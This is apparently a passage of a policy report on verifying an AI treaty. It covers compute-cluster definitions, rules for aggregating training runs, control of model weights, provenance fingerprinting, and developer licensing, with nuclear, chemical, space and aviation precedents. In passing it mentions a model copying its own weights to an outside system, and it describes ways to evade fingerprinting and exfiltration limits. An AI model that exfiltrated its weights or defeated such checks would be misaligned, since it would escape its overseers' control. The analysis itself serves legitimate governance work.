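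This is why the draft's definition of a cluster covers connected chips as well as chips in one place. Scher and colleagues set the connection limit at 25 gigabits per second because internet connections outside data centers are slower, so ordinary users would not exceed it by accident. An owner could deliberately stay below the limit by using ordinary internet connections. But the definition also covers chips that work together, so ten clusters that train one model would still count as one cluster of 160 chips, however slow the connections between them.

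The memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes helps restrict model size even if inspectors miss such a connection. Groups of chips that rarely exchange data usually each need a full copy of the model, plus the other data used to train it. A common training method takes about 16 bytes per parameter, so an unmonitored cluster using it could hold a model of at most roughly 80 billion parameters. Methods that use less memory would allow larger models.

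Article V allows small groups of chips to stay outside declared facilities only if they are "not rotated among sites to defeat monitoring". It also forbids states to "disaggregate, conceal, or otherwise reassign chips" to avoid declaring a cluster. A company that owned 160 H100s in one building when the agreement began could not split them among ten offices to avoid declaring them. But if another company later bought 16 such chips for each of ten offices and never connected them, it would have nothing to declare.

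Both prohibitions depend on the owner's purpose, which inspectors may find hard to prove. A company that moves its chips every few months might be avoiding inspectors or looking for cheaper electricity.

States must also make "reasonable efforts" to monitor chip sales, so that they notice when someone assembles a new cluster. Scher and colleagues considered requiring owners to register every chip at least as powerful as an H100. They decided against it, partly because they expect few such chips to be unaccounted for once governments have cataloged the larger clusters.

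The cluster rule ignores ownership, so a company gains nothing by giving each group of chips in a building to a different subsidiary. Borders are a bigger problem. If twelve H100s in France and twelve in Germany train a model together, they form a covered cluster, but each state is responsible only for clusters within its jurisdiction and has only twelve of the chips. The draft does not specify which government must declare the chips.

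### Adding up the training of one model

Successive training runs need their own counting rule, separate from any rule for chips. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute. Published estimates usually cover only the final pre-training run, not earlier test runs or later fine-tuning. If a treaty used the term "training compute" without defining it, a developer could argue that most of its work did not count toward the threshold.

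The European Union's AI Act counts computation much more broadly, applying its threshold of 10^25 FLOP to the "cumulative" amount used for training. In its guidelines on the act, the European Commission (2025) tells companies to "account for all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". Everything a company does to a model after the start of its main pre-training run counts as part of the same model, even after release. A company that expects to stay below the threshold must therefore keep counting and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross it.

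The European total also includes the computation used to generate private training data. If a company generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the computation used for all 100. The MIRI draft leaves a gap here, because a company could produce training data in advance and call the work inference. If a company combines the weights of several models, the European total includes the computation used to train each one.

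The European Commission excludes some computation that clearly helps produce a model. Companies do not have to count failed experiments that only taught their researchers something, the generation of publicly accessible data, or the training of a "parent" model used for distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. If a company trains one model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and then uses the same amount to train a second model on the first one's answers, neither crosses the threshold, although the second benefits from 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP of training.

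California's SB 53 also counts the operations used in "any subsequent fine-tuning" and similar changes toward the original run's total. The law applies to a developer that "has used, or intends to use" more than 10^26 operations on a model, according to the text in *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws. A company that plans to reach that total in several stages is therefore covered from the first stage.

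The California law adds affiliates' revenue together but does not mention affiliates in its rule for counting computation. If one subsidiary pre-trained a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and a sister company used another 6 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total would exceed 10^26. Under a literal reading of the law, however, neither company would have used that much itself. A court might well reject this reading, but a treaty could avoid the question by adding affiliates' computation together.

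The MIRI draft has no explicit rule for adding successive runs, but it counts "large-scale hyperparameter searches that update parameters" as training runs. In such a search, engineers train many versions of a model to find the best settings, such as how strongly each error changes the weights. Hundreds of small runs could therefore count as a single large run.

The three texts treat the same work quite differently:

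| Computation | EU guidelines | California's SB 53 | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later fine-tuning by the same developer | Added to the total | Added to the total | Counted as a separate run with a lower limit |
| Generating private training data | Added, including discarded data | Not mentioned | Unclear |
| Training a model that later teaches another | Left out | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
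| Experiments with different settings | Left out if they only inform researchers | Not mentioned | Large searches count as training runs |

A broad total is harder to calculate, and the European Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30 percent. That margin is reasonable for a duty to notify a regulator, but it would matter more under a ban. A company could estimate a run at 8 × 10^23 FLOP and actually use 1.04 × 10^24, which is above the MIRI draft's limit.

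### Groups of nuclear explosions

American and Soviet negotiators faced a similar problem in the 1970s, when they extended their limit on weapons tests to peaceful explosions. A large excavation could require several explosions almost at once. Seismometers in another country might record these as one large event and fail to measure each one separately.

The *Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty* (1976) limited single explosions to 150 kilotons and groups to 1.5 megatons, enough for ten maximum-size explosions. Explosions formed a group if no more than five seconds passed between successive explosions and if straight lines of no more than 40 kilometers each could connect all the sites. Ten explosives placed 40 kilometers apart in a line could span 360 kilometers and still be one group. This definition did not depend on intent, unlike the MIRI draft's rule about moving chips to defeat monitoring.

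A group of explosions could exceed 150 kilotons in total only if the other country could identify and measure each one. The U.S. Department of State's *Telegram 95986 From the Department of State to the Mission in Geneva*, a 1976 briefing for American diplomats, describes how the checks increased with the size of the group. Above 150 kilotons, foreign observers had the right to measure each explosion on site. Above 500 kilotons, they could also install a local network of seismometers, because a larger group made it easier to hide an undeclared explosion. According to the briefing, the Soviet Union had never before agreed to on-site observation on its own territory.

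The treaty's protocol made the five-second rule possible to check by requiring each country to announce the planned time of every detonation, to within a tenth of a second, at least two days ahead (U.S. Department of State, *Treaty on Underground Nuclear Explosions for Peaceful Purposes*, 1976). But the treaty entered into force only in December 1990, two years after the last Soviet peaceful explosion, so neither country ever applied these rules as binding law.

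The comparison with AI is also limited because the two totals serve different purposes. Ten explosions of 150 kilotons do not show a weapons designer that a 1.5-megaton bomb works. The negotiators mainly feared that a country would hide one oversized explosion among several others. Successive training runs, however, build on one another, so an AI treaty has to limit their total as well as measure each run. Time and distance would be poor tests of whether two runs belong together, because a developer can wait a month and continue training on another continent. A better test would be whether one run starts from weights or data that the other produced.

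The nuclear treaty also suggests a way to deal with training runs split across borders. Each country promised not to "participate or assist in carrying out" a forbidden explosion anywhere in the world. A similar promise in an AI treaty would cover a government that provided half the chips for a forbidden run while its neighbor provided the rest.

### Tonnes per plant and per site

The Chemical Weapons Convention adds up production over a calendar year, but which plants it counts together depends on the chemical. For Schedule 3 chemicals such as phosgene, companies add together the output of all the plants on a site. The UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance notes* (2025) give the example of three plants that expect to make 20, 5 and 15 tonnes of a chemical. None reaches the 30-tonne threshold alone, but the company must declare all three because the total is 40 tonnes.

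For unlisted organic chemicals that contain phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2022) applies the 30-tonne threshold to each plant's output of a single chemical. Two neighboring plants that each made 20 tonnes would both fall below the threshold, but if the chemical were on Schedule 3, their outputs would be added together and would exceed it. The 200-tonne threshold for other organic chemicals partly closes this gap because, according to NACWC, it applies to a site's total output.

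The UK government defines a site as a group of plants under one operational control that share services such as offices, laboratories and waste treatment. A company that makes 25 tonnes of phosgene in each of two towns therefore has two sites and declares neither. This gap is tolerable for chemicals because duplicating a factory is expensive and 25 tonnes of phosgene is an ordinary industrial quantity. Counting by site would be a weaker safeguard for AI, because a developer can move a half-trained model to another site by copying a file.

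### Rules that are too narrow or too broad

A narrow aggregation rule gives developers a reason to split training into parts that each stay below a limit. Suppose a company pre-trains a model with 9 × 10^23 FLOP, just below the MIRI draft's limit, then trains it further in ten runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP each. Every run is below the limit that applies to it, but the model has received 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training in total. The technical body could refuse to approve the later runs, since each is large enough to need permission, but the draft does not require it to.

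A broad rule prevents this but also covers work that nobody wants to ban. Suppose the draft adopted the European method, which counts the compute used to train any existing weights that a developer starts from. A hospital downloads a model that another company trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP and spends a few hours adapting it to summarize medical records. The total is already three times the limit before the hospital begins. Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by giving post-training its own limit, but that limit applies to each run separately, so it also permits the ten later runs in the first example.

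A treaty could instead give each existing model a total post-training allowance of 10^23 FLOP. The hospital would use a tiny part of it, while the company would exhaust it in its second run. But governments would have to decide who shares the allowance. If everyone with a copy of a published model shared it, strangers could use it up and leave none for the hospital. If each organization had its own, a company could give copies to several affiliates and later merge the results. The treaty would therefore need rules about who controls a company and when a modified model counts as new.

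The European Union's broad total has fewer immediate drawbacks because crossing the threshold only creates duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, another company that modifies a model takes on those duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training computation. Even so, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that tens of models would probably cross the EU threshold in the following months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it.

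Drafters could also treat the two totals differently, as the nuclear treaty did when it allowed groups of explosions above 150 kilotons but required closer measurement. A developer whose work exceeded the limit on a broad running total could have to report it and admit inspectors, while the ban would apply only to a narrower total that left out training done by unrelated organizations. The hospital would then have to file a form, and the company making ten successive runs would have to explain them to inspectors before finishing the series.

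## Model weights as the regulated object

Limits on training apply before a model exists. Once training ends, anyone who has the file of weights and enough chips can run the model without repeating the training. An agreement could therefore regulate the file itself, for example with rules on who may hold it and whether they may pass it on.

### A terabyte that leaves no gap when stolen

In physical terms, the weights are a long list of numbers on a storage drive. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters and its developer stores each one in a single byte:

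10^12 parameters × 1 byte = 10^12 bytes = 1 terabyte

Many laptops have a drive that can hold a terabyte, and an internet connection of one gigabit per second can carry that much data in a little over two hours.

A copy of a model's weights works exactly as well as the original, and the developer still has the original after someone steals a copy. An inventory therefore wouldn't reveal the theft, whereas a plant's accounts should eventually show a shortfall if someone steals 3 kilograms of plutonium. Inspectors could count the declared copies of a model, but they could never show that the count was complete.

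A thief also avoids the computation needed to train the model. Holding a terabyte of weights in memory takes at least 13 H100s, which have 80 gigabytes each. The MIRI draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, so a thief could run the stolen model for a few users without declaring anything. If the model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train, those 16 chips would have needed about 60 years to train it.

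Plan A would prevent theft partly by slowing a data center's outside connections so much that copying out a model would take decades. For a one-terabyte model to take 20 years, the limit would have to be about 1.6 kilobytes per second, or one page of text every two or three seconds. A data center that serves the public has to send out far more than that. If it sends a million four-kilobyte answers a minute, a thief who hid data in 1 percent of the traffic could copy out the whole model in about 17 days.

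### What each duty would let inspectors check

An agreement could require states to register models, protect them, keep them from spreading or delete them. Other states could check these duties to very different degrees:

| Duty | What inspectors can check | What they cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Whether a file matches its entry in the register | Whether unregistered models exist |
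| Security standards | Locks, access lists and network limits at declared sites | The protection of copies kept elsewhere |
| Ban on transfer or publication | Whether someone has openly published a model | Whether someone has secretly handed one over |
| Deletion | Whether a company has wiped a particular drive | Whether another copy remains |

Security standards are the most useful of these because they can prevent theft and inspectors can examine them on site. A government might still object to showing a rival how it protects its most valuable files, since that knowledge would also help a spy.

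A ban on publishing model weights mostly lets authorities punish the publisher afterward, which does not bring the copies back. Publication is visible to everyone, but theft is harder to punish because the victim has to notice it first. The European Commission expects providers of the most capable models to report serious security breaches, including cases in which a model copies its own weights to an outside system.

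Deletion is the hardest duty to verify. The Commission can order a company to recall a model from the market, which would end official sales and downloads but leave the copies already on other people's machines. A treaty banning possession, as Miotti and Wasil proposed, would have the same problem in every country.

Inspectors can easily check whether an exact copy of a model is registered. A register could list each file's hash, a short code calculated from the entire file, and inspectors could compare it with the hash of any model they found in a data center. But changing a single weight changes the hash, so a slightly altered copy would not match the register.

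### Four descendants of one model

A rule about a model therefore has to specify which altered versions still count as that model. Suppose the developer of the trillion-parameter model above trained it on five trillion tokens, which takes 3 × 10^25 FLOP by the usual formula. Other people can make new models from it in several ways.

A law firm might lightly fine-tune a large model by training it further on 10 million tokens of contracts. A hobbyist might compress it by rounding each weight to fewer bits (quantization) so that it runs on cheaper machines. Another might merge it with a related model by averaging their weights. A competitor might use distillation, training a smaller model from scratch on the large model's answers. The smaller model would contain none of the original weights but might have many of the original's abilities.

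The European Commission acknowledges that quantization, merging and distillation make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins. Someone other than the original developer who modifies a model becomes the provider of a new model, with a provider's legal duties, only if the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training computation. For this model, the line is 10^25 FLOP:

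| Derivative model | Computation used to make it | Result under the one-third rule |
|---|---|---|
| Light fine-tune | 6 × 10^19 FLOP | Far below the line |
| Compressed copy | Almost none | Far below the line |
| Merger | Almost none for the averaging itself | Unclear |
| Distilled model | Perhaps 10^24 FLOP | The rule doesn't apply, because this is a new model with its own provider |

It is unclear how the threshold applies to merged models. The Commission counts the compute used to train all the combined models toward the new model's total, but does not specify whether the person who merges them has "used" that compute for a modification. If they have, a hobbyist who averages two downloaded files in a few minutes could take on the same duties as a large company. Otherwise, practically no merger would reach the threshold.

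The distilled model's developer is its provider from the start. But the compute used to train the teacher model does not count toward the student's total, so the student stays well below the 10^25 FLOP at which the European Union presumes systemic risk. The Commission can still designate the student individually if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models, but officials would first have to learn what it can do.

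The rule covers a company that continues training someone else's model on a very large scale, in this case on about 1.7 trillion more tokens. The Commission reasons that the original developer could not have foreseen the risks of so large a change. It also says that few modifications currently meet the test, but it expects more to do so in the future.

The one-third threshold also misses small changes with large effects, which is a more serious omission. Reasoning training, as with OpenAI's o1, can greatly improve a model using a small fraction of its pre-training computation, so someone who improved a downloaded model this way would stay far below the threshold. Removing a model's safeguards can take much less computation than that.

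The original provider apparently remains responsible for modifications below the threshold, even those made by others, according to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025). An exception may apply if the modifier sells the model under its own name. A company that publishes a model can therefore be responsible for changes it cannot see or stop.

A treaty meant to halt progress would need a stricter test than one third of the original model's computation. For DeepSeek-V3, one third is about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, which is eleven times the post-training limit in the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues. The draft's limit is a fixed number of operations, so a modifier can't use more computation just because the original model was larger. But its definition of training covers methods that search or learn, so it probably doesn't cover merging two models by averaging their weights.

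### Tracing a model's parents

Whichever test a treaty used, inspectors would need to find out which model a file came from. They could not rely on developers to disclose this. Hugging Face hosted about 2.9 million models in July 2026, and more than 60 percent of its models name no parent, according to *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026).

One program reads the weights at the same fixed positions in two models and measures how closely they match. Fine-tuning barely changes most weights, so a fine-tuned model remains very similar to the model it was made from. A compressed copy of one Mistral model scored 0.998 against the original, where 1 is a perfect match, while an unrelated model of the same shape scored 0.003.

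Bin Adil and Aamir tested the program on 15 models whose origins the developers had documented, comparing each with eight possible parents. It identified the correct parent in all 13 cases where there was one, with no false matches among the other 107 pairs. It can also estimate how much each parent contributed to a merged model, because the merged weights are roughly a weighted average of the parents' weights. In one test, its estimates were within 0.011 of the published proportions.

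These results are encouraging but rest on few cases. A method that detects only about 80 percent of true matches could plausibly succeed in 13 cases out of 13, and one with a false-match rate of almost 3 percent could plausibly make no errors in 107 pairs. At that false-match rate, checking every model on Hugging Face against a single parent would produce more than 80,000 false matches. The actual rate is probably lower, since the test pairs were chosen to be difficult.

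The tests also did not involve a determined cheater. Someone can rearrange or rotate a model's weights so that the model behaves the same but its weights no longer match its parent's. *Ghost in the Transformer* (2025) compares singular values, mathematical properties that these changes don't alter. Bin Adil and Aamir warn that other attacks have defeated fingerprints once thought robust, and they don't claim their program can withstand every attack.

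*A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method for identifying models from the internal patterns associated with refusing a request. The paper reports high accuracy on 76 derivative models, including compressed, fine-tuned and merged ones, but the method is vulnerable to attacks that break a model's safety training. Treaty inspectors would especially want to trace models altered in that way.

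Developers could also plant a secret fingerprint before release, such as an unusual answer to a particular prompt. In tests reported in *CTCC* (2025), the fingerprint weakened as the marked model made up a smaller share of a merged model. A treaty could require such marks in new models, but a government that wanted to hide a model's origin would know to look for them.

Comparing weights cannot show that one model was distilled from another, because the student model never contained the teacher's weights. Investigators can compare the two models' answers instead, but models trained on similar internet text may give similar answers anyway. Records of who bought millions of answers from the teacher would probably be better evidence.

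Even a sound method for detecting copied models needs a tester that both sides accept. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between Huawei's Pangu Pro and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, while unrelated models usually score between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied copying, and Bin Adil and Aamir write that no neutral party could rerun the analysis. The United States and China would need to agree on a laboratory and a method before such a dispute arose. Testing would also require the weights of the suspected copy, which a government hiding a stolen model would not provide.

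### The American control on closed weights

The United States made the only major attempt to regulate model weights by law. In the final days of the Biden administration, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) created a new export-control category for model weights. It covered closed models (those whose weights are not public) trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, the department treated computation as a reasonable proxy for a model's performance.

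A company needed a license to send such weights abroad. It was exempt if the recipient had its headquarters in one of a list of favored countries and stored the weights in a facility that met certain security guidelines.

The rule also applied to weights that foreign companies produced on advanced chips subject to American controls, including versions later fine-tuned or quantized. A smaller distilled model would not have been covered unless its own training exceeded the threshold. Cloud companies that rented chips to foreign customers to train such models were supposed to ask whether the customer intended to export the resulting weights.

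The rule took effect on January 13, 2025, but companies had until May 15 to comply, according to Faegre Drinker, another law firm. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* recounts that the Trump administration announced that May that it would rescind the rule, arguing that it "would have stifled American innovation" and burdened companies. There is therefore almost no evidence of how well the control would have worked.

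One critic argued in a comment submitted through the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that limiting the spread of American models would weaken the country's lead, because developers need worldwide use of their models to collect data for further research. This objection is stronger against limits on access than against limits on copying the weights, since a company can serve foreign customers from servers at home.

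The exemption for open models is harder to defend. The rule did not control publicly available weights, as Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* explains. A company needed a license to send a closed model to one laboratory in Brazil, but it could avoid that requirement by publishing the model. The threshold would also have become less useful. According to Kaplan's December 2026 post for Anthropic, most Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, so the rule would not have covered them.

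In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a license before exporting or transferring either of two models, Mythos and Fable, to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Anthropic could not verify every user's nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone (Khawam, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, 2026). The department lifted the order on June 30. It could stop and restart access within weeks because the weights were on servers that Anthropic controlled.

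China proposed its own controls in October 2026. The draft covers 23 AI technologies and exempts those already public through open-source release or academic papers, according to Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026). AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would cover the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology, but not foreign customers' remote access. Both governments have written rules that cover closed models and exempt published ones. They might therefore find it relatively easy to agree to protect closed weights from theft, though each would presumably keep trying to steal the other's.

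### Open-weight models

Published weights are especially hard to regulate. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) argue in *Beyond the Binary* that developers of open models are rapidly catching up with the best closed ones, and that nobody can recall an open model after its release or keep users from removing its safeguards.

In the summer of 2026, some American officials suggested restricting Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation of American ones, according to Tech Policy Press. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table". According to Lawfare, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organizations signed a letter opposing broad restrictions on open models.

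Suppose a Chinese company publishes a trillion-parameter model and thousands of people download it the same day. The US government could sanction the company and forbid American cloud companies to host the model. That would make the model less convenient for law-abiding customers, but a criminal group with a copy and about a dozen suitable chips could keep using it. Khawam thinks export controls can still reduce the risks of open models, but only if they target the right chokepoints.

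Some writers conclude that governments should not regulate model weights. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that a mix of open and closed models spreads defensive tools widely, and that the firms providing access to models are often better placed to act, since a cloud company can cut off an abusive customer without affecting anyone else. An article in Just Security adds that most governments, universities and startups will never be able to build their own leading models, and would turn to Chinese ones if American companies stopped publishing theirs.

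American constitutional law is another obstacle. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech and recommends that any licensing system protect free expression in case they do. European law encourages publication by exempting providers of free, open models from some paperwork, although the European Commission notes that the exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk.

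These are good reasons not to ban open models in general or search people's computers for them, but weaker reasons for letting a developer publish a model that its own tests have shown could help someone make a biological weapon. Cloud companies cannot cut off a user who runs the model privately, so the last chance to prevent that use is before the developer publishes it. Tech Policy Press calls a ban on open models a terrible idea but argues that their developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks. A treaty could require tests before publication, but it would have to include every country with a capable developer, because people everywhere could download a model released in any one country.

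### Pathogens and weapon designs

Dangerous pathogens resemble model weights in that a small sample can become a large stock, so an inventory is of little use. In both cases, it is also hard to confirm that everything has been destroyed. After smallpox was eradicated, laboratories around the world destroyed their samples of the virus or sent them to two approved sites, in the United States and the Soviet Union. But in 2014 scientists found vials of it that the US government did not know it had, in a storage room on a government research campus near Washington.

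The comparison with pathogens fails after a release, because a contagious pathogen spreads by itself, while a model usually needs someone to supply chips and electricity, which governments can also restrict. Very few people have a legitimate use for smallpox, but millions use AI models for ordinary work. Unlike model weights, a pathogen also needs careful storage and can infect the thief. But strict controls can hinder defenders in both fields. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) argue in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* that American rules meant to stop the spread of biological weapons may be increasing the danger.

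Weapon designs are more like weights because they are pure information. The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union details of the American plutonium bomb in 1945 without the United States losing its design. Nuclear safeguards do not depend on keeping designs secret, because a country that has a design must still produce plutonium or highly enriched uranium.

Someone who steals model weights has much less work left to do than someone who steals a bomb design. Training, the expensive stage, is already finished, and the small number of chips needed to run the model is on general sale. Weights are easier to guard in one respect, though. A physicist can memorize the main ideas of a bomb and carry them out of a laboratory, but nobody can memorize a terabyte of numbers, so searching people for drives and limiting network traffic can stop a theft.

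## Developers as the regulated object

A company that holds a model can protect it by searching staff for storage drives and limiting network traffic, but only if it keeps doing both. The same company also vets new employees, guards its algorithms and decides how to use its models internally. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the law should cover all of this conduct together, which makes the company the regulated object.

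### Why regulate the company

Tests of one model at a time would miss dangers that do not come from any single model. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with a highly capable AI agent that lacks dangerous knowledge of biology and a weaker model that has it. Each might look acceptable in its own safety test, but the two together could pose a serious risk. A developer might also fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems.

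Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI with medicine and banking. American law regulates medicines mostly product by product, because what a manufacturer does after a pill leaves the factory rarely makes the pill riskier. But a failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe financial product risky, so many financial rules depend on the institution's size and other characteristics. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a widely used AI system is more like the bank's product, since its safety depends on constant monitoring for new attacks. This comparison fits models that a company runs on its own servers, but a model that anyone can download is more like the pill, because the company's later conduct hardly affects the downloaded copies.

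Regulating companies also avoids having to decide when an altered model counts as a new one. Ball and Ramakrishnan would require a company to report regularly on any major new capability or dangerous tendency in the systems it trains, stores or uses. The company would also report major decisions between these regular reports.

"Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance" includes a sample law that would cover any person or organization that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The figure is only an illustration. The paper argues that lawmakers would have to update a spending threshold less often than one based on FLOP, the number of operations used to train a model, because the companies at the frontier change more slowly than the models. It advises caution about using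 dangerous capabilities as the trigger, partly because a developer could then escape regulation by not looking for them.

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a company could not easily escape regulation by dividing its spending among subsidiaries, because courts and regulators already deal with this tactic. Banking regulators look at who controls a group of companies, and labor law can treat several firms as a single employer. Ball and Ramakrishnan also estimate that only five to ten American firms build frontier systems, so an attempt to split one up would be easy to notice.

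That answer is weaker for a treaty because it depends on a court that can demand a company's records, and that court would belong to one of the parties. A spending threshold is also harder to compare across countries. A Chinese laboratory that pays lower salaries, or gets free computing time from its government, could do the same research for much less money. A treaty could value computing time at a common price, but foreign inspectors would still need to trust the accounts, whereas they can count chips themselves.

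### Which companies American laws and bills cover

American lawmakers have mostly combined the two approaches. In California, a company becomes a regulated developer by training a model with more than 10^26 operations, and its revenue determines how strict its duties are. Legislators raised the revenue threshold for the stricter duties from $100 million to $500 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits to meet opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025).

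New York's RAISE Act at first covered a model only if it had cost at least $100 million in computation or was a distilled model. Maldonado recounts in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that amendments in March 2026 replaced both provisions with California's wording. Maldonado thinks all these definitions lack a strong technical basis and wants a federal agency to develop a definition based on capabilities.

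Members of Congress have put forward three more ambitious bills. The oldest is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July. It again starts with models above 10^26 operations, then sorts their developers into tiers according to revenue and AI spending over the previous three years, including those of affiliates:

| Tier | Revenue | AI development spending | Main added duty |
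|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Reports on models and safety incidents |
| Large | Above $50 million | At least $1 billion | A published safety framework, with a yearly audit of compliance |
| Very large | Above $5 billion | At least $10 billion | An outside assessment of whether its safeguards are adequate |

Each tier also has the duties of the tiers below it, according to *FRONTIER Act section by section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). The government would license the organizations that carry out the outside assessments, but not the developers. It could still order a developer to suspend or restrict a model, even one used only inside the company, according to the LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*.

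The FRONTIER Act's duties fall on companies, but what those duties cover still depends on the model. A developer is covered if it has trained even one "frontier" model, meaning one above 10^26 operations. A large developer's safety framework has to cover only its frontier models, so it could leave out every smaller one. According to Kaplan's December 2026 post for Anthropic, the models left out would include most of the Claude models released that year. The July text lets officials raise the thresholds as technology changes, but not lower them.

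The revenue tests leave another gap. In 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, started Safe Superintelligence, a company that planned to sell nothing until it had built superintelligence. A company like this could spend $10 billion on research and never count as "large" under the California law or the July bill. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test would cover it.

Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls the new version the least prescriptive of the three bills because it sets no binding federal safety standards. The July version would have overridden some state laws, but none of the three current bills overrides stronger state laws.

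Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. It would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organizations would do the verification. A company could presumably still train a model and use it internally without that approval, so the rule would not prevent theft or an accident before release.

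The SAFE AI Act would intervene earlier, by placing government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external use, Hashim and colleagues report. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, could impose "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the resources companies put into development. It could also require a specified level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

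Only the SAFE AI Act currently has sponsors from both parties. Their outline, published on November 19, includes civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Most of the other measures would take 18 months to start.

The laws and bills therefore attach their main duties to different things:

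| Law or bill | What the main duties apply to |
|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | The company's safety procedures, with a report on each model it releases |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | The company, with reports on its models and emergency orders against them |
| MONITOR Act | The release of a model |
| SAFE AI Act | The company's research and oversight, and each model before anyone uses it |

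### How licensing would work between countries

Because a treaty binds states, each state would promise to license its own developers. It would make unlicensed frontier development a crime, set license conditions at least as strict as an international minimum, inspect license holders and report to the other parties. Those parties would then review how well it had carried out these duties.

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 works partly this way. The Soviet Union wanted only states to operate in space, while the United States wanted to allow private companies. Under the compromise in Article VI, private activities need "authorization and continuing supervision" by the appropriate state, and each state bears international responsibility for its national activities in space, including private ones. If an American company breaks the treaty's rules, the US government is responsible even if it was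 not involved.

The Outer Space Treaty makes states responsible for what their companies do in space, and an AI agreement could borrow this rule almost unchanged. To hold the United States responsible for a forbidden training run at an American company, China would have to prove only that the run had taken place, not that the White House had ordered it. The treaty also requires states to supervise their companies, but it does not define adequate supervision and has no inspectors to check whether a state is providing it.

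Aviation has a stronger system. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits governments' safety oversight, including their laws, inspector training and airline licensing. The United States also does similar checks. In May 2021 the Federal Aviation Administration downgraded Mexico's safety rating because the country's regulator did not meet international standards. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones until Mexico regained the higher rating in September 2023. The restriction applied to well-run airlines too, which gave them a reason to press their government for improvements.

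*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes the same approach for AI. An International AI Organization would certify whole jurisdictions, not companies or projects. Certified states would refuse to import goods whose supply chains use AI from uncertified states, and could also refuse to export AI chips to them. A state might have to adopt both restrictions to become certified.

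The threat to withhold chips is the more practical of the two. Only a few firms make advanced chips, whereas by 2026 companies were using AI in so many products that customs officers could hardly tell which goods to stop. Certification would put much more pressure on a medium-sized country than on the United States or China, because few governments could afford to stop trading with either, and China is building its own chip supply chain.

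### Four difficult cases

**A military laboratory.** A defense ministry might train a model in its own laboratory, which has no revenue and may have a secret budget, so a financial threshold would be of little use. The July text of the FRONTIER Act also excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government" from its definition of catastrophic risk. International aviation law exempts military aircraft, and Trager and colleagues limit their proposal to civilian AI. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes a state responsible for the space activities of both its own agencies and non-governmental bodies, but requires it to authorize and supervise only the latter. An AI treaty could forbid the laboratory's work, but the state would be supervising itself. Other governments would have to rely on inspections of military data centers, which the MIRI draft requires.

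In 2022 BigScience, an open-source collective of more than 1,000 volunteer researchers, released BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters. It trained the model on a French public supercomputer with a grant of computing time worth about 3 million euros. By the usual formula, the training took about 4 × 10^23 FLOP, so the MIRI draft would have required approval for it. But BigScience was not a company, and its members lived in dozens of countries. A licensing law would have to choose someone to hold the license, perhaps whoever organized the run. The supercomputer's operator would be easier to find. If volunteers pooled their own chips over the internet, there might be no operator either, and the rules on connected chips would be a better safeguard than a license.

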